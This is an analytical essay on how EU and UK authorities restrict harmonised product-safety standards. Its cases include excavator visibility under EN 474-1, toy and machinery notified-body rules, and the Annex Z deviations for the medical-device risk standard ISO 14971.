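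The extra words also make mistakes easier to catch. In October 2021 this notice appeared in the same short annex as the confused one on EN 474-1. If the EN 474-1 notice had also described its two requirements in words, it would have contained a sentence about bucket couplers followed by one about the driver's view, and somebody would probably have noticed the mistake.

By contrast, the restriction on EN 1495, the standard for work platforms that climb a mast, does not indicate the hazard. It excludes one paragraph, part of another, a table and a figure, and removes the presumption for "the provisions of Directive 2006/42/EC" in general. The clause numbers refer to the 1997 text, although the listed version has a 2009 amendment. A manufacturer can see which parts of the standard not to rely on but not why, so cannot tell what a safe alternative would have to achieve.

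When a standard lacks a rule, a restriction has no clause to exclude, so it names the legal requirements that the standard fails to cover. EN 15194, the standard for electrically assisted bicycles, has two restrictions of this kind. One removes the presumption of conformity for the requirements on extreme temperatures, fire and explosion, and the other removes it for those on vibration, including the duty to provide measurements of the vibration that reaches the rider. This is the right form when a standard has nothing adequate on a hazard, because it leaves the whole subject to the manufacturer. It would be too broad for a standard with one weak clause among ten good ones on the same hazard.

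A notice can also limit a restriction with a number. On 18 March 2026 the UK restricted EN 50434, on mains-operated shredders and chippers, through the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0132/26* (2026). Britain kept the European system of listing standards after it left the EU, and calls a listed one a "designated standard". The restriction applies only to machines whose shredding parts can turn faster than 300 revolutions per minute. For those machines, it removes the presumption of conformity on ejected objects and on safe operation, including foreseeable misuse.

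The speed limit is a good boundary because anyone can measure it and it is clearly related to the danger, since a faster blade can throw or whip material harder. It is also harder to evade than the foot steering that helps define a wave roller, because a shredder maker cannot escape the British notice by renaming or reshaping the product.

The rest of the notice is worded less carefully. Its instruction that manufacturers consider "long objects such as tall trees" presumably refers to long branches, since the product is a household shredder that runs off the mains.

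| Standard | Text excluded | Limit on machines | Hazard stated in words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 474-1, visibility | One clause | Hydraulic excavators | Partly, through the clause title |
| EN 474-1, quick couplers | One annex section | Excavators and backhoe loaders | No |
| EN 13241, doors and gates | References to an older standard | None | No |
| EN ISO 11850, forestry | Part of a clause and of a table | None stated | Partly, as a first step height |
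| EN ISO 19085-3, woodworking | One point | None | Yes |
| EN 1495, mast platforms | Two passages, a table and a figure | None | No |
| EN 15194, electric bicycles | None | None | Yes |
| EN 50434, shredders (UK) | None | Over 300 revolutions per minute | Yes |

The headings have improved. The text on EN 474-1 was headed "Warning" in 2015, "Notice" in 2022 and "Restriction" in 2023. The 2023 decision also gives the row numbers of all restricted standards in its first article, so manufacturers can find them without reading the whole list. The toy list would benefit from the same changes.

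### Why there are so few

Such a shortcut is useful because the list is long. The main annex of the 2023 decision has 807 rows, and a row usually holds one standard with its amendments. Two rows are for standards on general principles, 105 for particular aspects of safety, and 700 for particular kinds of machine. Five rows, or 0.6% of the list, had a restriction, and all five were for particular kinds of machine.

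Another 94 entries covered older versions being phased out. Two of these, the 2019 version of EN 474-1 and the 2017 version of EN ISO 19085-3, also had restrictions. Including them brings the share to about 0.8%.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) describes EN 50434 and EN 62841-2-11, which covers powered reciprocating saws, as "subject to a restriction". The Commission added both restrictions after August 2023. The same decision adds more than sixty standards, including revisions of these two, and restricts none of them.

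The low share can be read in the same two ways as the low number of formal objections. In the standards' favour, many of the machines are old designs, and the committees that write the standards have decades of accidents to learn from. A committee can also fix a weak clause in the next edition before anyone objects, and the Commission can refuse to list a bad standard, but neither action would be recorded as a restriction.

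But the restricted standards suggest that the first check misses some gaps. At least nine machinery standards have had a restriction at some point since 2015, and at least four of them had previously been listed without one. EN 474-1 and EN 15194 were two of the four, and EN 15194 was still listed in October 2021 with no restriction on fire. The shredder standard dates from 2014 and was carried into the 2023 list without a restriction. These gaps were already in the standards when the Commission listed them, but the Commission found the gaps only later.

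For the 2023 decision, the European Commission assessed only the standards that CEN and CENELEC had newly drafted, revised or amended. It carried over the rest of the 807 rows from earlier lists. Some of those rows date back to the 1990s, and for them the absence of a restriction means only that nobody has successfully challenged the text since it was first listed.

The 0.6% figure therefore reflects only the gaps that someone noticed and pursued, so it is not an error rate. To estimate the error rate, an authority would have to pick standards at random and compare their clauses with the injuries caused by the machines they cover. The evidence here suggests that detection is weak, at least for hazards that are new or that the usual test measures poorly, but nine cases are too few to show how many gaps remain.

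On 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation will replace the directive, and the old list of standards will end along with its restrictions. A standard will need to be listed under the new regulation to give a presumption of conformity with it. Any restriction carried over will have to be written out again, which gives the Commission a reason to look at it again.

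## What a manufacturer must do where the presumption stops

A restriction removes the easy way to show that a product meets a legal requirement, but the requirement stays in force. After 28 January 2015, when the warning about EN 474-1 took effect, an excavator maker still had to build a cab from which the driver could work without endangering anyone. It could no longer show this by citing the standard's visibility clause and had to argue directly from the Machinery Directive, which contains no test method for visibility.

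### Making the case without the standard

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment. For an excavator, this means working out where people may be while the machine starts, travels and digs, and which of those places the driver cannot see. The manufacturer then tries to remove the blind spots by design, for example by lowering the engine cover. If it cannot, it adds mirrors or cameras. Warnings and instructions come last, for the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all the protective measures. The benchmark throughout is the state of the art, which CECE's *Formal objection against EN 474-1 referring ISO 5006* (2016) explains as "what is realistically achievable".

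All this has to go into the technical file, the documents a manufacturer keeps to prove compliance. Before the restriction, it was enough to record there that the manufacturer had applied the standard. After it, according to *Engins de terrassement* (2015), an article by Michael Thierbach of KAN in Hygiène et sécurité du travail, the file also had to show how the manufacturer had assessed and dealt with the visibility risk.

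The most detailed official advice from this period is *Earth Moving Machinery* (2015), a bulletin from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It notes that even after the restriction, an authority had to presume that a machine complied unless it had good reason to believe otherwise. This weaker presumption comes with the CE mark, and a restriction does not remove it.

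A manufacturer could therefore sell an excavator without first proving anything to an authority, but it had to have the proof ready in case an inspector asked for the file or someone was hurt. The German engineering association VDMA was particularly worried about accidents. KHL's *Earthmoving machine uncertainty* reports its warning that a manufacturer might have to prove that its precautions had been sufficient, "in other words that he is not at fault".

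### HSE's blind-spot map

HSE asked manufacturers and importers to review visibility across their product ranges and to improve the machines that needed it. It asked them to consider the existing test in ISO 5006, the amendments the standards bodies were drafting, and the state of the art. But HSE accepted that companies had designed many current models around ISO 5006 and might not be able to change them quickly. Where they could not improve a design in the short term, they had to revise the instructions to tell users about the residual risk.

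For this, HSE recommended a visibility map, a scale drawing in the operator's manual of the ground that the driver cannot see. The map covers the area between a rectangle 1 m outside the machine and a circle 12 m from the driver, or 24 m for the largest machines. The ISO test covered less, because it did not check the ground between those two lines. KAN's *Standardization of earthmoving machinery* describes a test in which the object must be visible at every point 1 m from the machine, and the tester then checks the permitted blind spots on the 12 m circle.

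The rest of the specification is mostly sensible. The manufacturer draws the machine in its travel position, with the attachments it is sold with. The map leaves out optional extras, so the manufacturer cannot improve it with a camera the customer has not bought. If the machine comes without attachments, the map must show the recommended attachment that blocks the most view. HSE suggested a test object 1.2 m high and 0.3 m wide, to represent a crouching person.

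HSE also wanted each map to state that the machine complied with the visibility requirements of EN 474-1, which is an odd thing to tell a buyer because the Commission had just found them too weak. Another statement had to explain that the map did not represent those requirements. A buyer who read both could easily be reassured by the claim of compliance.

The larger problem is that a map does not remove the blind spot. The parts of the directive that HSE quoted let a manufacturer inform users about risks that remain despite its protective measures, which differ from a blind spot that remains because the new cab is two years away. HSE in effect allowed a transition period that the Commission had not granted, and set no end date for it. This was probably realistic, since nobody can redesign a cab in a few weeks and a map helps the driver in the meantime, but it let manufacturers temporarily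 substitute disclosure for a safer design.

EU toy law is stricter about such substitutes. The recitals of the new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), rule out warnings on certain categories of toys if the warnings conflict with how children will foreseeably use the toy. The stated aim is to stop manufacturers from using warnings to get round the safety requirements. A wave-roller maker would be unlikely to comply by leaving the wheel exposed and adding a label that tells small children to keep their fingers away.

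A map also shows where the blind spots are but not which matter most. In a separate research report, HSE describes a method based on "visibility risk zones". The method defines the areas around a machine that the operator needs to see and those where visibility aids are necessary. HSE considers it more risk-based than the ISO 5006 test.

### The five recommendations as a stand-in

Inspectors had the same difficulty as manufacturers. Pierre Picart of the French labour ministry chaired the market surveillance authorities' task force on earth-moving machinery. Writing for KAN, he recalls that losing the presumption left the authorities asking what concrete criteria to use to judge visibility.

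The authorities responded with five recommendations, which also guided the revision of ISO 5006. These included a direct view wherever possible and a test object 1.0 m high instead of 1.5 m. The recommendations had no legal force, and following them gave no presumption of conformity. People also disagreed about how strict they were. Picart describes them as criteria that a machine had to meet for its visibility to be adequate. CECE told manufacturers to "consider" them, and said that the 1.0 m object was not technically feasible for every machine, so companies should see how close they could get. The authorities had allowed some flexibility, asking for the lower object "where necessary" in their original text and making allowance for machines such as dozers in a later version quoted by CECE.

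By the middle of 2015, an excavator maker could find three different heights in reputable documents: 1.5 m in the standard, 1.2 m in HSE's bulletin and 1.0 m in the recommendations. The choice could decide whether a design passed. If the driver can see nothing lower than 1.15 m at some point beside the machine, a worker bending down there with the top of the helmet at 1.1 m is out of sight. HSE's map would still mark the spot as visible, but a test with the 1.0 m object would fail it.

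### Who decides what the state of the art is

The recommendations also left open whether an excavator without cameras was still up to date. VDMA had published a position paper for manufacturers and operators that doubted camera systems were ready. The civil engineering committee of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, answered the paper almost line by line (DGUV, 2016).

VDMA argued that a camera used as a protective measure must meet EN ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, and that no camera system on the market did. It classed the available products as "comfort systems" that might freeze or show a delayed picture. DGUV replied that a camera is a visual aid, not a control, and falls under a different standard, ISO 16001, which allows a delay of at most 300 milliseconds. Good systems already had shorter delays, it said, and their screens went blank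 if they failed, so the driver would know at once.

VDMA's worry was reasonable, because a driver who trusts a frozen camera picture may be in more danger than one who knows there is no picture. DGUV still had the better argument, since manufacturers had for years been fitting cameras to road-rail excavators. But its evidence was about high-quality systems, so it showed that good cameras existed, not that every camera on the market was good enough.

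DGUV called the left-hand exterior mirror on excavators an excellent aid and did not want cameras everywhere. It objected to the mirrors on the right-hand side of larger machines, where the driver might have to check two, one of them up to 45 degrees behind, while the excavator swung round several hundred times a shift. The draft revision of ISO 5006 permitted aids within a 270-degree arc. CECE defended that figure as leaving manufacturers free to choose the technology.

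A standard normally settles this kind of dispute. Without one, the legality of a new excavator fitted only with mirrors depended on whether the manufacturer or the inspector had read VDMA or DGUV. World Highways reported at the time that it was unclear when a machine met the legal requirements.

Customers also could not easily find out whether a manufacturer had considered the five recommendations. VDMA held that the technical file was an internal document that authorities could request but buyers could not, and that manufacturers would supply no declarations beyond the usual one. DGUV asked how customers were supposed to know. HSE's map was a partial answer, because buyers could at least see the result.

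### Had the machines become dangerous?

In March 2016 CECE gave the industry's view of the restriction, arguing that losing the presumption did not mean that the machines "have become either dangerous or non-compliant". It said that CE marks and declarations of conformity remained valid and that the warning did not apply to machines already on the market. It added that no European market surveillance authority had taken safeguard action, the formal step against an unsafe product, over the visibility of earth-moving machinery.

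Much of this is correct. A notice in the Official Journal does not change a machine, and CECE pointed out that many suppliers had long done more than the standard required. But CECE understated the European Commission's finding by calling it a "doubt" about the standard. The Commission had concluded that machines built to the standard did not give the driver enough visibility to work safely. By that finding, an excavator that met only the minimum was already dangerous before January 2015.

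The absence of safeguard action proves less than CECE suggested. Until January 2015, an authority that wanted to act against an excavator's blind spots had to overcome the presumption that the standard was good enough. Few authorities would choose to attempt that, so their inaction is weak evidence that the machines were safe. By March 2016, the restriction on that presumption had been in place for only fourteen months.

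CECE also told manufacturers that they needed no additional documents. This is correct for the documents that accompany a machine, but it could mislead a company about its technical file. KAN's *Earthmoving machinery* states that manufacturers had to furnish more detailed evidence of conformity than before.

Owners of older machines had the least to do. CECE advised them to modify a machine only if a risk assessment of the site showed a need. HSE likewise reminded site operators that they had to assess the risks themselves, whatever the manufacturer had done, and that they could add cameras or keep pedestrians away from the machines. In Germany, the accident insurer VBG's guidance *Sicht an Erdbaumaschinen* cites the Commission's 2015 decision as the reason for checking the view from machines.

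### What changed on building sites

The best evidence of a practical effect comes from the German state of Baden-Württemberg. According to its *Baumaschinen*, the state's market surveillance authority had been explaining the problem to manufacturers and dealers since 2015 and demanding measures beyond the criteria in the standard. This fell short of safeguard action, but the authority could hardly have applied such pressure while the presumption was intact.

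During a campaign from 2019 to 2021, the authority's inspectors visited dealers and hire companies and assessed the view from several newer machines. They found that side cameras were becoming steadily more common and that manufacturers were making them standard on hydraulic excavators. The inspectors judged the cameras sufficient on the machines they checked and required no changes over visibility. The same campaign led to orders over quick couplers, so the inspectors were evidently willing to use their powers.

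This is consistent with the restriction having pushed manufacturers to redesign, but does not prove that it did. The inspectors saw a small number of newer machines in one state. A revised ISO 5006 had also come out in 2017, and CECE's *Operators field of view* says it addressed all five recommendations. The restriction may have contributed to the revision too, since *Hygiène et sécurité du travail* reports that the debate over the presumption sped up work on the standards.

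There appears to be no published comparison of accidents caused by poor visibility before and after 2015. The Baden-Württemberg report gives accident figures only for quick couplers, and it still describes workers being run over because the driver could not see them. DGUV claims a substantial fall in accidents among road-rail excavators with cameras, but gives no numbers. Those machines had carried cameras for many years, so the claim concerns cameras, not the restriction.

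Picart cites an estimate by INRS, the French occupational safety institute, that better direct visibility could prevent around a third of the accidents or make them much less severe. This estimate can't be counted as the benefit of the restriction, because it concerns what drivers can see with their own eyes, while the documented change was the spread of cameras. Direct visibility may have got worse on some models, because new emissions rules required larger engines and exhaust systems. At a field meeting in March 2015, participants compared two generations of a machine and saw that these larger parts could cancel out earlier improvements to the view.

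Better data may not arrive soon. A contractor studying machinery accidents told a meeting in April that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail, according to the European Commission's draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Participants wanted the study to establish whether the machine itself had been at fault in each accident. Without that information, nobody can say how many injuries a gap in a standard causes or how many a restriction prevents.

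### When a gap brings in an outside checker

EU law does not require a notified body for excavators, so the same company that had relied on the faulty clause decided whether its replacement was good enough. For some other products, a restriction also changes who does the checking.

The 2009 Toy Safety Directive requires a third-party examination when a relevant harmonised standard has been published with a restriction. The new regulation keeps this rule but adds that the restriction must be "applicable to the toy in question". This addition is useful because EN 71-1 covers almost every kind of toy, so the old rule, read literally, could require a doll maker to use a notified body because of a restriction about wave rollers.

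Under the new regulation, the notified body examines the type of toy and issues a certificate, and the manufacturer must make sure the toys it produces match that type. The certificate must be reviewed at least every five years, and sooner if, for example, the materials or components change.

Even if the Commission has not restricted a standard, the manufacturer needs a notified body if the listed standards do not cover all the safety requirements relevant to the toy, or if it has applied them only in part. The manufacturer identifies the relevant requirements in its own safety assessment. If it notices a hazard missing from the standards, it must therefore go to a notified body without waiting for the Commission, but a manufacturer that carelessly overlooks the hazard may go on checking its own toys, at least until the Commission restricts the standard. The explicit rule on restrictions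 is valuable because it applies whether or not the manufacturer noticed the hazard.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 reaches a similar result in a different way. The European Commission explained at the April meeting that machines in Part A of the regulation's Annex I always need a notified body. For machines in Part B, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A standard with a restriction does not cover the requirement named in the restriction, so the manufacturer of a Part B machine to which the restriction applies can no longer assess conformity itself.

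| | Toys: Regulation 2025/2509 | Machinery: Regulation 2023/1230 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 August 2030 | 20 January 2027 |
| Products that a gap can send to a notified body | Any toy | Machines in Annex I, Part B |
| Effect of a restriction | Explicit trigger, if it applies to the toy | Indirect trigger, because the standard no longer covers every relevant requirement |
| Other triggers | No standard covers all relevant requirements; standards not applied or only partly applied; manufacturer sees a need | Standards missing, incomplete or not fully applied |

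The machinery rule could soon affect many companies. Around 670 existing standards were under review for listing under the new regulation, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where necessary, especially for new or updated requirements such as those on AI safety. A standard that a manufacturer has used for years might no longer exempt it from an outside check. If its machine already has a type-examination certificate under the old directive, the manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate that covers only the new AI or cybersecurity requirements.

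To speed up the review, some participants at the meeting proposed adopting the most restrictive option wherever the standards bodies disagreed with the consultants who assess standards for the Commission. This would get standards onto the list sooner, but each extra restriction could require manufacturers to take more Part B machines to a notified body, including some whose standards were adequate.

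A notified body assesses a product independently, but it still has to do so without an adequate rule where the standard has a gap. One that examined a wave roller in the autumn of 2025 had no adequate listed rule for protecting a child's fingers from the turning wheel. It could look at the draft of the next EN 71-1, much as HSE had told excavator makers to follow the draft changes to ISO 5006, but the draft gave no presumption of conformity. Notified bodies could also reach different conclusions about the same design. In the machinery sector, they try to prevent this by agreeing common positions, called Recommendations for Use, and the April meeting endorsed sixteen of them.

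## Declaring the limits inside the standard: medical devices and general standards

The Commission publishes its restrictions on a standard in the Official Journal, often years after listing the standard. A standards body can instead declare the limits in the standard itself, in Annex Z.

Annex Z maps a standard's clauses to legal requirements. The committees of CEN and CENELEC introduced it in 1994, according to *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024) by MDCG, the group that coordinates the member states' work on medical devices. If a standard covers a requirement only in part, the annex should make this clear so that manufacturers know where they must do more. Consultants working for the Commission check drafts at three stages, and the Commission cannot list a standard that lacks an adequate Annex Z.

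The annex matters most where a European standard copies an international one, as is common for medical devices. The technical text is then substantially the same everywhere, and CEN adds only a European foreword and Annex Z. If the text falls short of EU law, CEN can declare the shortfall in the annex without requiring a change to the international standard, as it did in 2012 for ISO 14971.

### The objection to ISO 14971

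ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer that follows it identifies the hazards of its device, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, reduces the risks it considers too high, and keeps monitoring them after the device is on sale. The manufacturer must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (ISO, *Medical devices*, 2019).

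For about ten years this caused little trouble in Europe. In October 2010 a regular international review confirmed the current edition by a broad majority. The following month the European Commission lodged a formal objection, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z in EN* (2014). The British standards body, BSI, dates the Commission's concern to 2011 in *Medical devices. Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012). The Commission could object itself because the regulation that now lets only governments and Parliament object did not yet exist.

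The objection covered eleven standards. The Commission wanted either the standards bodies to change them or companies to stop citing them in their technical documentation, according to RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards*. CEN regretted the action, which it called "unjustified", according to a headline in the trade journal Clinica.

Two standards managers at large manufacturers, Chuck Sidebottom of Medtronic and Dave Osborn of Philips, explain the dispute in Pharma IQ's *What Does Annex Z of EN/ISO 14971* by a change in who oversaw the directive. In 2009 responsibility for medical devices moved from the Commission's enterprise department to its consumer department. In their view, the new officials interpreted the same directive differently from nearly everyone else. This may well be how the dispute began, but it does not show that the old reading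 was right.

CEN published a new edition in July 2012, about twenty months after the objection. It left every requirement unchanged and rewrote only the foreword and the Z annexes. CEN avoided the kind of wait that excavator makers had for a revised visibility test only because it declared the gaps instead of closing them.

### The seven deviations

The new edition has one annex for each of the three directives on medical devices. Annex ZA, in CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), deals with the main directive, from 1993. It begins by stating that following the standard alone does not achieve full conformity with any of the essential requirements. Of the six requirements in its table, it marks one as covered, two as partly covered and three as not directly covered.

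CEN then lists seven "content deviations", places where the standard departs from the directive or might seem to. For each, it states what the standard allows, what the directive requires and what the manufacturer must therefore do.

| Deviation | Under ISO 14971 | Under the directive, according to Annex ZA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible risks | The manufacturer may discard them | It must take all risks into account |
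| 2. Acceptable risks | The manufacturer sets the threshold, and only risks above it seem to enter the overall weighing | It must reduce all risks, and weigh them together against the benefit, before it applies any threshold |
| 3. How far to reduce risk | "As low as reasonably practicable", which can include cost | "As far as possible", with no room for economic considerations |
| 4. Weighing risks against benefits | Needed only if a risk is unacceptable | Always needed, for each risk and for all of them together |
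| 5. Protective measures | The manufacturer may stop once a risk is acceptable | It must use safe design, protective measures and user information together, unless an extra measure would not improve safety |
| 6. Safe design | "Inherent safety by design", with no definition | Inherently safe design and construction |
| 7. Information for users | Safety information counts as a way to control risk | Information does not reduce the risk any further |

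The sixth deviation is mostly a matter of wording. Several of the others arise because the standard lets manufacturers choose their own threshold. A company that sets the threshold high can skip more of the weighing and stop adding protection sooner. It could follow every clause of the standard and still sell a device more dangerous than the law permits.

The format is better than that of most machinery restrictions, because an engineer who reads Annex ZA also learns what the law requires instead.

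### "As far as possible" and the question of cost

The third deviation caused the most argument. The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from an annex to ISO 14971 that explains risk concepts. Under this approach, a manufacturer can stop reducing a risk when the effort would be out of proportion to the further reduction, and CEN notes that this includes an element of cost. The directive, however, requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

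Suppose an extra sensor would make rare overdoses from an infusion pump even rarer but double the pump's price. The standard would allow the manufacturer to leave the sensor out because of its cost, but Annex ZA would not allow that reason.

Manufacturers and notified bodies raised two objections in the 2014 consensus paper. One was that "as far as possible", read strictly, has no stopping point. Almost any device could have another sensor or alarm, and adding them might make devices too expensive for many patients. This objection is serious because a patient who goes without a pump may be worse off than one whose pump lacks the extra sensor.

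The other objection was legal. Since it was first published, the 1993 directive had included a recital requiring any reference to "reducing" risk to be interpreted in light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". That is hard to reconcile with CEN's statement that the directive leaves no room for economic considerations.

The recital also requires economic considerations to be compatible with a high level of protection. The most natural reading is that manufacturers can use cost to choose between two designs that both protect patients well, but not to justify a design that doesn't. On that reading, Annex ZA went too far by ruling out cost, but the Commission was right to be concerned about a standard that set no minimum level of protection.

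### Whether benefits must always count

The 2007 text of ISO 14971 provided that a manufacturer "may" review the evidence on whether the medical benefits outweighed a remaining risk, if it judged that risk unacceptable and could not practicably reduce it. The same applied to the overall risk. If the risks met the manufacturer's own criteria, it did not have to consider benefits.

According to CEN's fourth deviation, the directive requires this weighing in every case. Even a small risk is hard to justify if a device does patients little good, yet the device would pass under the standard if each of its risks were below the manufacturer's threshold. Many small risks can also add up to a large one, which a manufacturer might miss if it checks each risk separately against a threshold.

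The argument for weighing a device's overall risk against its medical benefit is therefore strong. The argument for weighing each risk separately, which Annex ZA also required, is weaker. A device can have a hundred minor hazards, such as a slightly sharp edge on its casing, and comparing each one with the medical benefit would mostly produce paperwork.

### How the deviations became audit questions

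In April 2013 Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, published four questions for its members' audits in *Position Paper EN ISO 14971:2012*. For newer devices, manufacturers had to show that they had considered the annex. For older devices that would stay on sale, they had to present plans for assessing and dealing with its effects. Team-NB pointed out that the directives had not changed and that some manufacturers would already comply.

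The consensus paper followed eighteen months later, with six questions. Some of them were noticeably softer.

| Subject | Annex ZA, 2012 | Team-NB, April 2013 | Consensus paper, October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risks | As far as possible | "As much as possible" | To an acceptable level, as the paper defines it |
| Weighing each risk against benefits | For every risk | For all risks | Only for risks that remain unacceptable |
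| Weighing all risks together | Always | No separate question | Always |
| Information for users | No further reduction in risk | Warnings may help, if the manufacturer checks that they work | Instructions can reduce risk, but disclosing a remaining risk cannot |

The paper's results depend partly on the assumption that "risk" in the directives means "unacceptable risk" in ISO 14971. If that is correct, much of the conflict disappears, because the duty to reduce risks as far as possible applies only to risks the manufacturer has already judged unacceptable. But the dispute was about whether a manufacturer may apply its own threshold first, and the paper assumes an answer without arguing for it.

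The paper's own threshold is also too narrow. It treats a risk as acceptable if death or serious deterioration of health is unlikely. Read literally, it would allow a device that often caused minor burns.

Twelve of the eighteen people in the working group came from manufacturers or their associations, and six came from notified bodies. The cover states that the Commission had not accepted the document. A manufacturer that followed the document could expect an easier audit but had no assurance that a market surveillance authority would agree.

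The paper improved on the annex's treatment of user information by distinguishing instructions that help users avoid harm from statements that a danger remains. HSE's blind-spot map for excavators was of the second kind. A rule to keep everyone at least 12 m from a working excavator would be an instruction, and would reduce the risk if people obeyed it. The notified bodies also asked manufacturers to show that such information was effective, which is sensible because people often ignore warnings.

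More broadly, the manufacturers complained that the annex was impractical. Sidebottom said that on one extreme reading almost no medical device on the European market met the requirements, yet people were using millions of devices safely every day. He gave no figures, and a device may work safely most of the time even if its maker has not reduced the risks as far as the law requires.

He had a better point about the standard itself. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable, but that level must comply with the law where they sell the device. A manufacturer could therefore follow both the standard and the directive by choosing criteria strict enough for the directive. CEN later based its new annex on much the same idea.

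### The 2019 edition and the new annex

ISO published a revised ISO 14971 in December 2019, and CEN adopted it as EN ISO 14971:2019. The final draft had five Z annexes, three for the old directives and two for the new EU regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). CEN published the standard without them. According to BSI's *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements*, comments from the independent review of the annexes were taking a long time to resolve, and CEN did not want to delay the technical text.

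Manufacturers could use the new edition as a guide to good practice, but without an Annex Z it could not give a presumption of conformity. In December 2021, CEN added the annexes in an amendment, A11, but only for the two new regulations. The Commission listed the amended standard under the Medical Device Regulation in a decision of 11 May 2022, according to CORE-MD's *New publication of harmonised standards under the medical devices regulations*. The regulation had applied since 26 May 2021, so for nearly a year manufacturers had to comply with it without a presumption of conformity from its main risk management standard.

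The list of seven deviations no longer appeared. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* describes the new link between the standard and the law as stronger, and notes that the regulations set more detailed requirements for the risk management process than the directives did. The amendment did not change the technical text.

Several changes in the law made the mapping easier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to have a risk management system and sets out its steps, from a plan for each device to the use of experience after sale. These steps closely match the clauses of ISO 14971, so CEN could link them one by one, although in 2012 it had called such links "not meaningful". The regulation also extends the presumption of conformity to process requirements, including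 those on risk management.

They also dealt with the main disputes over substance. Reducing risks as far as possible now means doing so "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". If the extra sensor on the infusion pump set off so many false alarms that it interrupted treatment, the manufacturer could leave it out. The definition does not mention price, so it is less clear whether the manufacturer could also leave the sensor out if it made the pump too expensive for hospitals to buy. In the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, legislators used the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" for some requirements, although CEN had told manufacturers in 2012 not to apply that concept on economic grounds.

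The law stayed closer to the Commission's position on benefits. Manufacturers must minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and those risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The law moved towards the standard on thresholds and warnings. Manufacturers must manage risks until they judge the remaining risks acceptable, and safety information counts as a way to control risk, after safe design and protective measures. Manufacturers also have a separate duty to tell users about residual risks.

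### What the new annex still leaves out

The amended standard also has considerable limits. In CEN's *Medical devices* (2021), twelve of the seventeen entries in the table for the Medical Device Regulation state that the standard covers the process but not its "device-specific execution". The standard therefore covers the duty to evaluate the risks of an infusion pump, for example, but not whether the manufacturer evaluated them correctly.

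The regulation's first requirement, that devices must be safe and effective, is not in the table. According to a note, the standard does not address any requirement missing from the table. A manufacturer can therefore follow ISO 14971 in full without gaining a presumption that its device is safe.

CEN also required the manufacturer to make sure that its criteria for acceptable risk comply with the regulation. This condition replaces much of the 2012 list with one sentence, but it is somewhat circular. A presumption is supposed to save the manufacturer from proving compliance another way, but here the manufacturer must first show that its criteria comply.

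Someone who reads only the Official Journal will not see these limits. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021), the entry for EN ISO 14971 names the standard and its amendment but states no restriction. Manufacturers have to open the standard and find the limits in its annex. That is reasonable for an engineer who uses the standard every day, but a hospital buyer who sees it on a certificate could easily overestimate what it covers.

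### Types A, B and C in machinery

Machinery law has a similar problem with general standards. In its 2023 list, the European Commission sorts standards into three types and prints a note above each group explaining how much presumption of conformity it gives.

A-type standards set out basic concepts and design principles. One of them, EN ISO 12100, covers risk assessment and risk reduction for all machinery and is the nearest equivalent to ISO 14971. The Commission states in its note that using an A-type standard alone is not enough to ensure conformity and "does not give a full presumption of conformity".

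B-type standards each deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, such as emergency stops. They give a presumption of conformity with the requirements they cover, but only if a C-type standard or the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the standard's solution is adequate for the machine. Safety components sold separately get the presumption directly. C-type standards each cover a category of machine with similar uses and hazards. They give a presumption for every requirement they cover when applied on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and they take precedence if they differ from an A-type or B-type standard.

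A manufacturer designing a conveyor belt might use all three. It would use EN ISO 12100 to work out where the belt could crush someone's hand. EN ISO 13854, a B-type standard, gives minimum gaps that prevent crushing, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether a gap or a guard is better at that point. EN 620, a C-type standard, gives specifications for fixed belt conveyors that carry bulk materials.

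The notes are useful because they apply to every standard of a given type from the day it is listed, before anyone has found a fault. But they are less precise than an Annex Z. Under the note on A-type standards, a manufacturer gets no "full" presumption of conformity, but the note does not list the requirements for which there is a partial one.

### What a process standard can prove

ISO 14971 and EN ISO 12100 each describe a method for managing risks. An auditor can check a manufacturer's plan, list of hazards, criteria and records of what it did about each risk to see whether it followed the method. Compliance is good evidence that the manufacturer managed risks systematically, but it does not establish that the product is safe.

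Two pump makers could both follow ISO 14971 in full while one accepts a serious overdose in every 100,000 treatments and the other accepts one in every 10 million. If each pump only just met its maker's limit, the first would cause serious overdoses a hundred times as often. To distinguish between the pumps, an auditor would have to judge the limits themselves, and the standard contains no figure to judge them against.

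A method also depends on its user to think of the hazards. A wave roller's maker who never noticed that the wheel could catch a child's fingers could still produce a risk file that looks complete. The file would help an inspector spot the omission only if the inspector already knew about the hazard.

Process standards are still worth using. In the 2012 annex, CEN reported that the authorities "strongly recommend" ISO 14971 because, in their experience, it leads to better compliance with the law. No figures support this, but it is believable, since a company that has to write down its hazards will probably find more of them.

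The presumption of conformity should match what the method can prove. The companion standard on quality management, ISO's *Medical devices* (2016), gets this right. Its Annex Z links it to the manufacturer's general duties and to the legal requirements for a quality management system, both of which concern how the company works. The presumption for EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, should be set with the same care.

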